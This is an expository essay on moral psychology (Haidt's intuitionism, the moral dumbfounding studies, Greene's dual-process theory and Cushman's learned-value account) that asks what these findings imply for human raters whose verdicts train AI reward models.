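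If people perceive right and wrong, reward models may not need raters' reasons. Raters who can't explain their verdicts could still provide good training examples, and the psychological experiments in which people stick to a verdict after running out of reasons for it would be less worrying than they seem. Some philosophers go further and deny that any moral principle is both universal and informative. If they are right, a developer who replaced the examples with a list of rules would always leave something out.

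But a learner can also pick up the wrong feature from its examples. Kilov and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which language models scored very well on sets of moral questions, yet changed their verdicts when the researchers reworded a question in morally irrelevant ways. The models had learned a feature that usually accompanied the right answer but stopped doing so when the wording changed.

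Bird-watchers can catch such mistakes by checking a doubtful identification against a field guide or a specimen. A reward model learns only from the raters' verdicts, so if most raters miss the father's question about the phone, the model will learn to miss it too.

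## Verdict first, reasons afterwards

A developer could find out what raters noticed by having them type their reasons for choosing one answer over another. A reason like "his father keeps asking about the phone" would give a reward model more information than a click does, but this helps only if the reasons raters type contributed to their verdicts. According to Haidt's social intuitionist model, the reasons people give for their moral judgments usually didn't contribute to them.

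### The six links

The model has six links, some within one person's mind and some between people. In the link Haidt calls intuitive judgment, a situation triggers an intuition and a verdict appears in consciousness without effort. For example, the rater reads both answers and A simply seems better. Post hoc reasoning follows if the person needs it. They search for arguments to support the verdict they have already reached, as a lawyer builds a case for a client. These arguments may be good, but they are rationalisations if they played no part in producing the verdict.

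Two more links run from one person to another. In reasoned persuasion, people tell others their reasons. Haidt thinks this seldom changes anyone's mind, and that when it does, the argument works by giving the listener a new intuition. In social persuasion, one person's judgment influences another's without any argument. If a friend complains about how Robert treated her, you will probably think worse of Robert just because she does, unless he is a friend of yours too.

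The remaining two links are private, and Haidt expects both to be rare. In reasoned judgment, a person overrides an intuition by logic alone, mainly when the intuition is weak and they have attention to spare. If the intuition is strong, they may state the reasoned verdict while still holding the intuition. In private reflection, thinking about a case brings up a new intuition that conflicts with the old one, often because the person imagines being in someone else's place. They then follow the stronger intuition or use a rule to choose between them.

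The rater who switched to answer B on the way home could have done so by either private link. The rater may have imagined lying in the father's bed, wondering why one son never called, and felt how bad that would be, which would be private reflection. Or the rater may have concluded that a father has a right to the truth about his own children, while still finding A more appealing. That would be reasoned judgment, and Haidt would expect A to keep some of its appeal afterwards.

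Reasons therefore matter in this model, but other people's reasons are more likely to change our judgments than our own are. People rarely use reasoning to question their own attitudes. Haidt cites a 1979 experiment in which students with strong opinions on the death penalty accepted research that supported their view and criticized research that didn't. Someone who disagrees with them will criticize the research they accepted. Haidt expects two people to converge if at least one of them starts without a strong intuition, but if both feel strongly, arguing may drive them further apart. A rater who works alone gets few reasons from other people beyond the argument in answer B.

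Haidt offered the model as a proposal and said that the evidence for each link came partly from outside morality. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a 2015 review, points out that most research on motivated reasoning concerns judgments about oneself, where people have an obvious interest in a flattering conclusion, while moral judgments often concern strangers. The review finds some evidence that people also justify moral judgments after the fact, but treats this as separate from the claim that intuitions cause those judgments. People could make up reasons afterwards even if, as Fine suggests, earlier reasoning had produced the verdict.

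### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for the model comes from interviews about a story in which Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) used this story in interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. The interviewer asked whether the act was wrong and then argued against the student's reasons, bringing up the contraception, for example, if the student mentioned inbreeding. Many students ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. The paper calls this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons".

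At the start, 20 per cent of the students thought the act was acceptable, and by the end 32 per cent did. So the interviewer's arguments persuaded about four people, and most of the others kept their verdicts.

The students also discussed Kohlberg's story about Heinz and the stolen drug, which has plenty of arguments on both sides, and comparing the two stories is more telling than these percentages. Only two students said they couldn't explain their verdict about Heinz, while 23 said so about Julie and Mark. A psychologist argued with the students about both stories, so how unsettling that is can't be the whole explanation.

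The study has had far more influence than its size justifies. Lund University's psychology department issued it as a 29-page report that never went through peer review. McHugh (2018) complains in a doctoral thesis on dumbfounding, *“It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!”*, that several theories of moral judgment drew on a phenomenon for which this study was the only direct evidence.

### Did anyone believe the story?

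In the story, nobody comes to any harm, but readers may not believe this. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's claims were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that nothing bad would happen to them or those close to them as a result.

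Royzman and colleagues then ran their own version of the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of the act. The interviewer told nearly all of these 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked again for their reasons. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they picked from a list fell from two to 0.3. Fifteen students, most of them after being told there was no harm, chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, so by the usual signs they were dumbfounded.

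All 21 then said that they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured, or thought they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible. They still believed in the harm after they stopped mentioning it. This also weakens the comparison with Heinz, because an interviewer has no equally simple way to rule out the obvious reasons in that story.

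In a final study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who condemned an act despite having no reason to by their own standards. To qualify, a student had to believe that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral rule is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students qualified, and four of them had condemned the act. In interviews, one of the four withdrew the verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third had meant only that society disapproves. The fourth kept both the verdict and the principle, and could not or would not resolve the contradiction. The researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

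This is a strict count, since only the 14 students without a reason could have been dumbfounded. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* add that Royzman and colleagues left out the comparison with Heinz, so they didn't test the original prediction that harmless taboos produce more dumbfounding than other cases.

The study does suggest that people's reasons and verdicts are correlated. Ten of the 14 students without a reason approved of the act, whereas about 32 of the other 39 condemned it. This pattern could arise because beliefs about harm produced the verdicts or because the verdicts produced the beliefs. Haidt had raised the same difficulty about abortion. People who think that life begins at conception mostly oppose abortion, but some may hold that belief because they already oppose it.

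Royzman and colleagues concede that some of their students may have inferred that an act was harmful from their judgment that it was wrong. They reply that these students still sincerely believed in the harm, and so had a reason. That answers the charge that the students had no reasons, but it doesn't show that the reasons produced their judgments, because a sincere belief can still be a rationalisation.

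### How common is it?

*Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) tried to measure how often people lack a reason for a moral judgment, using four scenarios. In interviews, 17 per cent admitted to having none. In a computer task, where participants could select a statement saying they had no reason, 20 per cent of a college sample and 16 per cent of an online sample did so. Including people who typed only an unsupported declaration, such as "it's just wrong", raises these figures to 32 and 24 per cent. The rates were higher still in an earlier version of the computer task, which offered such a declaration as one of the options.

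Whether to add these people is debatable. McHugh's thesis treats "it's just wrong" as a failure to answer the question. But when Royzman and colleagues asked six students to expand on such remarks, all six appealed to a rule or code of conduct. Royzman and colleagues seem right, at least about incest, because a person who thinks incest is forbidden has a ground for condemning Julie and Mark, even if they can't say why it is forbidden. The lower figures are therefore the better estimates.

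McHugh and other colleagues later found dumbfounding in Chinese and Indian samples and in one mainly from the Middle East and North Africa (*Just wrong?*, 2023). In the Indian and Middle Eastern samples, the highest rates came from the Switch dilemma. This is odd, because turning a trolley away from five people isn't disgusting or taboo, and "five is more than one" is an easy reason to think of. Some participants may have ticked the option that took the least work, a doubt the lecture notes raise about the earlier computer tasks.

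*Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), from the same team as the 2017 study, answers Royzman and colleagues more directly. It argues that ticking a reason on a list is weak evidence that the reason guided the verdict. If it did, people should also be able to state it unprompted and should apply it in other situations. Few participants who condemned the act on grounds of harm did all of this. Once the researchers stopped excluding people merely for ticking a reason, they again found dumbfounding.

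Requiring people to state their reason is too strict, because it assumes that a verdict can't be based on something the person is unable to state, which is the point in dispute. Consistency is a better test, but it is also tricky to apply. Most people condemn a drunk driver for endangering others but don't condemn a sober driver, who also endangers others a little. These judgments look inconsistent only if we overlook that the size of the risk matters.

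### Risk and disgust

*A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) also uses the example of drunk driving. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong, because they could have killed someone. Readers might likewise accept that Julie and Mark came to no harm but condemn them for taking the risk. The interviewer's reminder that nobody was hurt doesn't answer that objection.

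Stanley and colleagues found that people who thought harm more likely also judged the acts more wrong in all six stories. But disgust predicted the verdict more closely than perceived risk did in five of the six. Royzman and colleagues, however, had found that disbelief in the story's harmlessness predicted condemnation better than disgust did. They measured disgust by asking students about nausea, gagging and loss of appetite six weeks after the students gave their verdicts, so their test may have understated disgust's role.

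Correlations can't show which came first, so Stanley and colleagues also ran an experiment with 636 people. Participants read either a story in which Julie and Mark are first cousins or one about a woman who cooks and eats human flesh from a laboratory. Some then read about three ways the act could have caused harm, and others read about three neutral ways events could have gone differently. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, thinking about possible harm raised the average rating from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the woman.

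These effects are small, but they show that reasons can change verdicts, which the earlier studies could not establish. Haidt's model could still explain them, because the participants read somebody else's list of dangers, which could have changed their verdicts by prompting a new intuition. The experiment shows that verdicts respond to risk when someone points it out, but not how many people had thought of the risk for themselves.

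### What a missing reason shows

Stanley and colleagues cite the philosopher Joshua May for the point that people may have reasons they can't immediately state. May's book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018) defends the rationalist view that moral judgment is largely a matter of reasoning, though he thinks much of that reasoning is quick and unconscious. A dumbfounded person may have inferred that an act is dangerous or breaks an important rule without being able to retrace the inference.

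An intuitionist can answer that this concedes the main point. Haidt reserves the word "reasoning" for processes that are at least partly conscious, so he would call May's unconscious inference an intuition, and their disagreement is partly about that word. But intuitionists also have evidence that people handle reasons badly. In experiments that Stanley and colleagues describe, participants who considered arguments against their decisions in moral dilemmas rarely changed their minds, and the way they judged the arguments made them more confident. Rationalists have evidence too: reminding people of a moral principle they accept can lead many of them to revise a verdict that conflicts with it.

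Footbridge is a better case than Julie and Mark for working out what it means when people can't explain a verdict. Even Thomson had trouble explaining why it differs from Switch, yet the same difference in verdicts appeared in every country that Awad and colleagues studied. Something about the cases reliably changes the verdict, whether or not people can name it. People who can't state a reason may still have had one they couldn't access, and their verdict might change if that reason were removed.

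Putting a verdict into words also seems to be a separate task from reaching it. The lecture notes mention a study by Haidt's group in which distracting people with a second task made them more dumbfounded but didn't change their verdicts or how easily they could be persuaded. The group never published the full results. McHugh's thesis tested two explanations of dumbfounding in seven further studies and found only weak support for either. In 2021, McHugh and colleagues turned instead to the idea that moral judgment is a skill of categorizing, which people can have without being able to define the categories.

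Haidt's claim that people often reach a verdict first and find their reasons afterwards therefore seems sound, at least in some cases. Dumbfounding does not establish the stronger claim that reasons seldom help to produce verdicts.

### Asking raters why

A developer who asks raters to explain their labels should expect real reasons, rationalisations and mixtures of the two. A rater who types "A is kinder" may have cared about kindness but chosen A more because it was shorter. In experiments on choice blindness, people have even given reasons for choices they did not make.

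How the developer asks for reasons will affect the answers. If the box is compulsory, everyone will type something, including raters who would otherwise have admitted they had no reason. If the developer tells raters that length and tone don't matter, they may leave out reasons they still act on, as the students in Royzman and colleagues' study did.

To tell real grounds from rationalisations, the developer has to change the stated ground and see whether the verdict changes too, because a good rationalisation reads just like a good reason. Suppose that 100 raters prefer answer A, of whom 60 say that it is kinder and 40 give other reasons. A week later, the developer shows them a similar pair about a different family, with the opening of B rewritten to be as warm as A's. If 36 of the 60 now choose B but only 4 of the 40 do, kindness was probably a real ground for many of the raters who cited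 it. If 40 per cent of each group choose B, warmth may still affect verdicts, but the raters' explanations don't help the developer tell whose verdicts it affected.

Some raters would pick B the second time anyway, so the developer also needs a comparison group that sees the new pair without the rewrite. The same kind of test could check the reasons an AI judge writes. With people, though, the first round may influence the second. A rater who chose A for its length and then typed "kinder" may start looking for kindness in later pairs, so a reason that began as a rationalisation would pass the test.

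## Does thinking longer change moral verdicts?

A developer could try to improve raters' verdicts by giving them more time instead of asking them for reasons. More time can help only if it changes some verdicts, and psychologists have spent over twenty years testing whether it does. Much of this work tests a theory by Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, who gives deliberation a larger role than Haidt does.

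### Greene's theory

According to Greene's dual-process theory, people reach moral verdicts in two ways. One is automatic and emotional, and tends to produce rule-based (deontological) verdicts, such as that pushing a man off a footbridge is wrong however many lives it saves. The other is deliberate, weighs harms against benefits, and tends to produce greater-good (utilitarian) verdicts, such as that pushing him is acceptable because it saves five people.

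On this theory, Footbridge provokes a strong emotional reaction that deliberation seldom overrides, while Switch provokes a weak one or none. That difference would explain why more people accept the one person's death in Switch, and the explanation wouldn't require the principle that Foot and Thomson were looking for.

If people need to deliberate to reach a greater-good verdict, hindering deliberation should produce more rule-based verdicts, and encouraging it should produce more greater-good ones. On Haidt's model, neither should make much difference, because people mostly deliberate to defend a verdict they have already reached.

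Greene's early evidence came from brain scans. In 2001, he and his colleagues compared "personal" dilemmas such as Footbridge, in which someone seriously injures a particular person rather than redirecting an existing threat, with "impersonal" ones such as Switch. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with controlled thinking. Greater-good verdicts in personal dilemmas also seemed to take longer. But as Kahane (2012) explains in *On the Wrong Track*, this difference disappeared when researchers used better-matched dilemmas. People tend to give unusual answers slowly, whatever the answer is, and few people favor pushing the man in Footbridge.

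Kahane also points out that Greene makes two separate claims, one about where rule-based verdicts come from and one about where greater-good verdicts come from. Evidence that Footbridge upsets people supports only the first. The second matters more to a developer who wants to give raters more time, because it implies that extra thought would change their verdicts.

Greene and colleagues tested that claim in 2008. They had 82 people judge dilemmas, some of them while also searching for digits. The extra task didn't reduce the number of greater-good verdicts, although the theory had predicted that it would. It slowed those verdicts by about three quarters of a second but not rule-based ones, which Greene and colleagues took as support for the theory. The psychologist Dries Bostyn lists two later studies, with 311 and 85 participants, that didn't find the slowing.

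### Hindering and encouraging deliberation

Researchers have tried several ways of changing how much people deliberate. They set a deadline or impose a delay. They give participants something to memorise, such as a pattern of dots, because deliberation needs working memory and intuition supposedly doesn't. They tell participants to think carefully or to go with their gut. Some tire participants out or put them under stress beforehand, and one study kept 26 people awake for 53 hours.

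None of these methods is ideal. A tight deadline may stop people from understanding the story, and an instruction to think carefully may suggest which answer the researchers expect. Remembering a few dots may not prevent deliberation, since people can still compare five lives with one while doing it.

Small studies often found what Greene predicted. In two experiments with 67 and 80 participants, people who answered quickly gave more rule-based verdicts in difficult personal dilemmas. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) later reported much larger experiments in Sweden, Austria and the United States. About 1,100 people judged Switch, Footbridge and two similar dilemmas either under time pressure or after a delay, and about 300 judged them with or without a memory task. Neither the timing nor the memory task affected their verdicts.

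*Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) listed twelve publications that found the predicted pattern and ten that didn't.

### Asking the same people twice

Comparing separate groups can only show whether the overall split of verdicts changes. In 2019, Bago and De Neys asked the same people twice. Participants first answered under a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, then answered again with as much time as they liked. More than 70 per cent of the greater-good verdicts that people gave after reflection were the same as their first answers. If greater-good verdicts came from deliberation that overrides a first reaction, most people who ended with one should have started with a rule-based verdict.

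Some participants may have repeated their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide some of the effect of thinking longer. But that can't explain why so many gave the greater-good answer under pressure. A better objection is that the deadline and the dots didn't prevent all deliberation, since it takes very little to notice that five is more than one.

*Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017) looked for signs of doubt in people who gave rule-based verdicts. In the first of three studies, 261 people each judged four dilemmas. Two were in the usual form, and two were reversed, so that intervening would kill the larger group to save the smaller one. People have little reason to feel torn about a reversed dilemma, because moral rules and the greater good both count against intervening. People who gave rule-based verdicts were less confident about the usual dilemmas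 than the reversed ones, so they had apparently considered how many people intervening would save and still followed the rule.

Memorising a complicated pattern of dots didn't reduce this doubt. If people had to deliberate to see the case for saving the five, the memory task should have made them feel less torn. Białek and De Neys conclude that people start with two intuitions, one against harming the man and one for saving the five.

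Greene has accepted much of this. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he gave up the idea that the rule-based response starts earlier, but maintained that the two responses come from different processes, one more emotional and the other more rational. His main evidence is that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion, give far more greater-good verdicts than healthy people do, while patients with damage to the hippocampus give more rule-based ones. He now connects the two processes with different ways of learning the value of actions.

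The revised theory may well be right, but it is less useful for predicting how raters will judge when given more time. People may still need to think to choose between two competing intuitions, but the theory no longer gives a strong reason to expect that thinking longer will favour the greater good.

### Two meta-analyses

Two recent meta-analyses seem to disagree about Greene's original prediction. One, published in 2024, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants and found no statistically significant effect. The other, *Intuitive deontology?* (2025), by Alina Fahrenwaldt, Jerome Olsen and colleagues, combined 139 studies and found a small but significant effect.

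The 2024 analysis reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread, while *Intuitive deontology?* reports an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1.18 means that thinking intuitively multiplies the odds of a rule-based verdict by 1.18. If half of people would give a rule-based verdict after deliberating, the odds are 1 to 1. Thinking intuitively raises them to 1.18 to 1, so about 54 per cent (1.18/2.18) would give a rule-based verdict.

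A standard formula converts g into an approximate odds ratio:

odds ratio = exp(g × π/√3)

With this conversion, the two results look much more alike.

| | 2024 analysis | *Intuitive deontology?* |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 68 | 139 |
| Separate effects | 109 | 731 |
| Reported result (95% confidence interval) | g = 0.06 (0.00 to 0.12) | odds ratio 1.18 (1.10 to 1.26) |
| As an odds ratio | 1.11 (1.00 to 1.24) | 1.18 (1.10 to 1.26) |
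| Rule-based verdicts given intuitively, if 50% after deliberation | 53% (50% to 55%) | 54% (52% to 56%) |

The estimates differ by about one percentage point, and their confidence intervals mostly overlap. The main difference is that the larger analysis is precise enough to rule out zero, at least before adjusting for possible bias.

The analyses also differ in which experiments they cover. The 2024 analysis left out studies that asked people what they would do rather than what was right, and studies that tried to change deliberation by altering people's mood or having them read in a foreign language. *Intuitive deontology?* included about twice as many studies, so its criteria were probably broader.

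Journals' preference for positive results could explain an effect this small. The 2024 analysis found suspiciously few small published studies with results against Greene's prediction. One correction, which adds the studies that seem to be missing, moved the estimate to −0.02. A second correction moved it to −0.11, which would mean that deliberation slightly favours rule-based verdicts, but this method tends to overcorrect.

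A defender of Greene could reply that many of the experiments failed to change how much people deliberated. Studies that checked and found that their method had worked produced a significant average effect of 0.11, equivalent to a move from 50 to 55 per cent, but this was not clearly different from the effect in the other studies. Experiments that combined several methods, which should have affected deliberation most, produced a small effect in the wrong direction. Personal dilemmas, which Greene considers the right test, produced an average effect of only 0.03.

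The true average effect is therefore probably between zero and a few percentage points. Results varied across studies by more than chance would explain, so deliberation may matter more in some circumstances. The 2024 analysis found larger effects among students than among other participants, and in Europe than in North America. Greene had predicted neither difference, and the theory doesn't explain them.

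### People who reason well

Patil and colleagues instead compared people who differ in how well they reason. Across eight studies with 4,204 participants, they measured reasoning with questionnaires, puzzles and brain anatomy. People who scored higher tended to give more greater-good verdicts.

That could happen because good reasoners care more about saving lives or because they mind harming people less. To separate these possibilities, several of the studies used a method called process dissociation, which compares dilemmas where harm serves the greater good with dilemmas where it doesn't. It assumes that a person follows the greater good with probability U, and that when they don't, they reject harm with probability D. This gives two equations:

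share of pointless harms rejected = U + (1 − U) × D

share of useful harms rejected = (1 − U) × D

Suppose Ann rejects 90 per cent of pointless harms and 60 per cent of useful ones, while Ben rejects 60 per cent and 30 per cent. Subtracting each person's second rate from the first gives U = 0.3 for both, but D is 0.86 for Ann and 0.43 for Ben. Ben would choose the greater good more often in dilemmas like Footbridge, but only because he is less averse to harm.

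Patil and colleagues found that better reasoners scored higher on U but no differently on D. This supports Greene's link between reasoning and greater-good verdicts, but the study compared different people, so it doesn't show what happens when one person thinks for longer. Someone who enjoys hard problems may have decided years ago how to trade off lives and now reach a verdict at once, like the experienced judges Fine described. Ten more minutes wouldn't give another rater those years of experience. Across the 12 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis that manipulated deliberation and measured U, the average effect was again small (0.11) and not quite significant.

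A greater-good verdict is also poor evidence that a particular person deliberated. *Cold or calculating?*, a brain-imaging study, found that such verdicts were more common among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but also among people who scored high on psychoticism, a trait associated with low empathic concern.

### When the quick verdict serves the greater good

Kant held that you must not lie even to prevent a murder. Most people find it obvious that you should lie, so their quick verdict favors the greater good, and siding with Kant takes some effort. Kahane uses this example to argue that Greene confused how people reach a verdict with what the verdict is. In Footbridge, the intuitive verdict happens to be rule-based. Researchers who study only cases like that can't tell whether the differences they find come from following a rule or from giving the answer that seems obvious.

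Kahane et al. (2012), in *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment*, scanned people's brains while they considered cases where the intuitive verdict was to follow a moral rule and cases where it was to break one. Differences in brain activity depended mainly on whether a verdict was intuitive, rather than on whether it was rule-based. Counterintuitive verdicts of both kinds were harder to reach and came with more activity in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, which suggested emotional conflict.

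Kahane also doubts that people who accept pushing the man are reasoning as utilitarians. A utilitarian would say that the bystander must push him, but most people who accept pushing say only that it is permissible. Everyone can see that five lives outnumber one, so the arithmetic probably takes little effort. Kahane thinks the hard part is weighing a duty to save people against a duty not to harm them, which might lead to either verdict.

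The rater's change of mind about the dying father doesn't fit Greene's original prediction well. Answer A appeals at once because it spares a dying man pain. On the way home, the rater thought about what the father might do with the news, which is a matter of consequences, but also about whether his family owed him the news. If that sense of obligation was decisive, the rater moved from a greater-good verdict to a rule-based one. In a meta-analysis that measures movement towards the greater good, this would be a negative effect and would cancel out somebody else's change of mind in the other direction. The average effect can therefore be near zero even if deliberation changes many verdicts.

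### What people think about

Thinking can also make people pay more attention to rules. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Each participant judged 48 dilemmas that varied in costs and benefits and in whether a moral norm forbade or called for an action. The researchers told some participants to think about reasons for their answers and others to rely on their intuitions.

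Participants who thought about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences in only one. The extra time they took did not consistently explain the difference. In the third experiment, another group thought about their intuitions instead, and their sensitivity to norms did not rise in the same way. The effect apparently depended more on what people thought about than on how long they thought.

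The researchers did not control which reasons participants considered, so it is unclear why norms gained the most. Perhaps people who expect to justify a verdict think of norms first, because a norm such as "don't lie" is easy to state and defend. If so, a developer who asks raters for reasons might push their verdicts towards whatever is easiest to put into words.

Research on punishment also suggests that what people deliberate about matters. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* found that people were less likely to punish others for failing to cooperate when under time pressure, and more likely to do so after reflection. But people who deliberated about fairness were more likely to punish than those who deliberated about their own interests.

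### Good arguments and time to consider them

Extra time might help raters more if they also had a strong argument to consider, because on their own they may only repeat the thoughts they already have. Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested this in 2012 with a story about consensual incest between adult siblings, much like the one about Julie and Mark. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong, and some had extra time to consider it. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when participants had the extra time.

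Two larger replications did not reproduce this finding, so it is not good evidence for giving raters both arguments and time. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports both replications, in which Czech students had either no time or two minutes to reflect on the argument. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made a difference. Among 717, the strong argument had a very small advantage, and time to reflect did not increase it.

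The 2012 paper also reported that people gave more greater-good verdicts after taking the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, records two failed attempts to repeat this experiment.

People's minds may be unusually hard to change about incest. Stanley and colleagues did shift verdicts about cousins having sex by pointing out possible harms, but those harms gave people more reasons for a condemnation many already felt, whereas the argument in the 2012 experiment had to overcome that feeling. Most raters probably feel less strongly about whether to tell a dying man that his son has died, so a good argument might have more effect on them. Still, the Czech results count against assuming that people given two minutes to think will find a good argument more persuasive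 than a bad one.

### More time for raters

If deliberation affected raters as much as *Intuitive deontology?* estimates, giving them more time would have little effect on a reward model. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the estimated odds ratio of 1.18 would change the gap between two scores by ln 1.18, or about 0.17. By comparison, a 75 to 25 split corresponds to a gap of 1.10.

A small change in the overall split can hide many changes of mind. Suppose that after thinking longer, 14 raters in 100 switch from A to B and 10 switch from B to A. The split moves by only four points, although 24 people changed their verdicts. Most experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis compared separate groups, so they could not have detected these individual switches. To detect them, a developer would have to ask the same raters twice, as Bago and De Neys did.

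Sacrificial dilemmas are also a poor guide to how people rate a chatbot's answers. They take a few sentences to describe, state the relevant facts outright, and usually set one obvious consideration against another. A rater may have to read a long message and two long answers, work out which details matter, and perhaps check whether the advice is accurate. Extra time could help with all of this even if it didn't change how the rater weighs honesty against kindness. It could also weaken the pull of answer A's warm opening, since in the generosity experiment, what people looked at first affected their choices only when they were hurried.

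Some differences between the experiments and rating work suggest that extra time would matter less for raters. The experiments often compared people who had only seconds to answer with people who had as long as they liked, whereas the rater already had most of a minute. In many pairs, one answer is obviously better, and more thinking should not change that verdict. Raters who are paid a fixed amount per label also have little reason to use extra time for thinking.

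More time would probably most help a rater who has missed something, such as the father's repeated question about the phone. A rater who has noticed the question and still finds A kinder may need a new consideration or someone else's objection to change their verdict.

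## Moral intuitions as learned values

The rater's sense that answer A is kinder presumably comes from years of seeing how people take bad news. In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed an account of how experience produces such intuitions, and Greene's revised theory builds on it. On this account, an intuition is the value a person has learned to attach to an action because of what followed it in the past. When people deliberate, they instead work out an action's value from its likely outcomes.

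### Two ways to value an action

Cushman took the distinction from computer science, where researchers call the first kind of learning "model-free" because it needs no model of how actions lead to outcomes. The learner keeps a value, Q, for an action in a particular context and adjusts it after each experience:

Q becomes Q + a(r − Q)

Here r is the reward that followed the action, which can be negative, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The second kind is "model-based", and uses beliefs about what the action will lead to:

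value of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Suppose a nurse has worked for years on a ward where, after she told dying patients bad family news, they had nobody to talk to and relatives complained, so telling has a learned value of −8 for her. She moves to a hospice where a counsellor sits with each patient, and telling yields +4. If the learning rate a is 0.1, the first time she tells a patient there closes a tenth of the gap between −8 and +4.

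| Experiences at the hospice | Learned value of telling |
|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 |
| 1 | −6.8 |
| 5 | −3.1 |
| 10 | −0.2 |
| 11 | +0.2 |

Telling still feels wrong to her after ten good experiences, and its learned value becomes positive only after the eleventh. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value would become positive after two, but a single freak result would also move it halfway toward that result.

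She could get the answer right on her first day by calculating outcomes. If telling has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a proper goodbye, worth +7, and a 20 per cent chance of causing distress, worth −8, its value is 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 8, or +4. But this works only if she has the probabilities right. If she uses the old ward's odds, with the two percentages swapped, she gets −5 and reaches the same wrong answer as her outdated feeling.

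The example also assumes that she keeps telling patients. If she avoided whatever felt wrong, she would never have the eleven experiences, and the value could stay at −8 for the rest of her career. In practice she might learn from watching colleagues, since people also acquire such values from what they see and hear.

### Evidence for learned values

The standard demonstration uses a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Researchers take it out, let it eat until it loses interest in food, and put it back. The rat keeps pressing under some conditions and stops under others, so rats seem able to value actions in both ways.

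People also react to actions apart from their results. Cushman and colleagues had participants perform pretend violence that they knew would hurt nobody, such as shooting someone with a fake gun. The participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched somebody else do the same thing. In other studies, people who said they would be upset by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save several, even when the two questions were asked two years apart. How upset they said they would be at seeing a footballer break a leg predicted their verdicts weakly or not at all.

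This gives a simple explanation of why people judge Footbridge and Switch differently. Pushing people usually ends badly, in childhood and in films, so people learn a negative value for pushing but not for flipping a switch. The explanation implies that pushing the man with your buttocks should seem less wrong than pushing him with your hands, because people rarely do harm that way, though Cushman did not test this himself.

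The account also fits moral dumbfounding. A learned value contains no record of the outcomes that produced it, so people who have to justify one search for bad outcomes. But the story about Julie and Mark is a poor example of learning from reward, because the aversion to incest seems to be partly innate, as Cushman acknowledges.

### Intuition as a trained skill

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks intuitions come from a flexible learning system that keeps updating its evaluations. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he objected to the view that they are automatic, push-button responses. His main example, retold in Greene's *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), is a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. She has presented strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury, and at first she can't say why. She follows a growing feeling that she should drop her detached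 manner, speaks from the heart, and wins.

The jurors had found her cold and condescending. That was a good reason to change her approach, and she responded to it before she could put it into words. Railton defends moral intuition by arguing that it can work the same way. Like Stanley and colleagues, he thinks people who condemn Julie and Mark may be reacting to the risk the siblings took.

*Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017) also gives reason to doubt that intuitions must be model-free. When a rat approaches a fork in a maze it has explored, activity in its mental map runs ahead down each path. While it rests, its brain also begins to construct shortcuts it has never taken. Rats presumably do this without deliberating, so people may be able to simulate how a father would take some news without consciously working it out. Railton argues that people learn to model one another's aims and feelings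 with the same general abilities they use to learn about the physical world.

Children's behaviour offers some support. Railton (2020) writes in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that three- and four-year-olds will question an authority's rule if they think it is unfair or causes inappropriate harm. That would be surprising if they merely valued whatever adults rewarded.

Greene accepts that some intuitions may be model-based, but doubts that this makes them much more flexible. If the rules of English grammar changed, newly correct sentences would still sound wrong to people who knew the new rules. An unconscious model of right and wrong might be just as hard to correct.

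### Greene's case against intuition on unfamiliar problems

Greene argues that learning produces good intuitions only if the learner's experience is representative and the feedback matches what the learner values. The footbridge dilemma fails the first condition. Violence against an innocent person nearly always has bad results, but in this dilemma, pushing the man has the best available result by stipulation. People's horror at pushing him comes from the ordinary cases, where such violence does harm.

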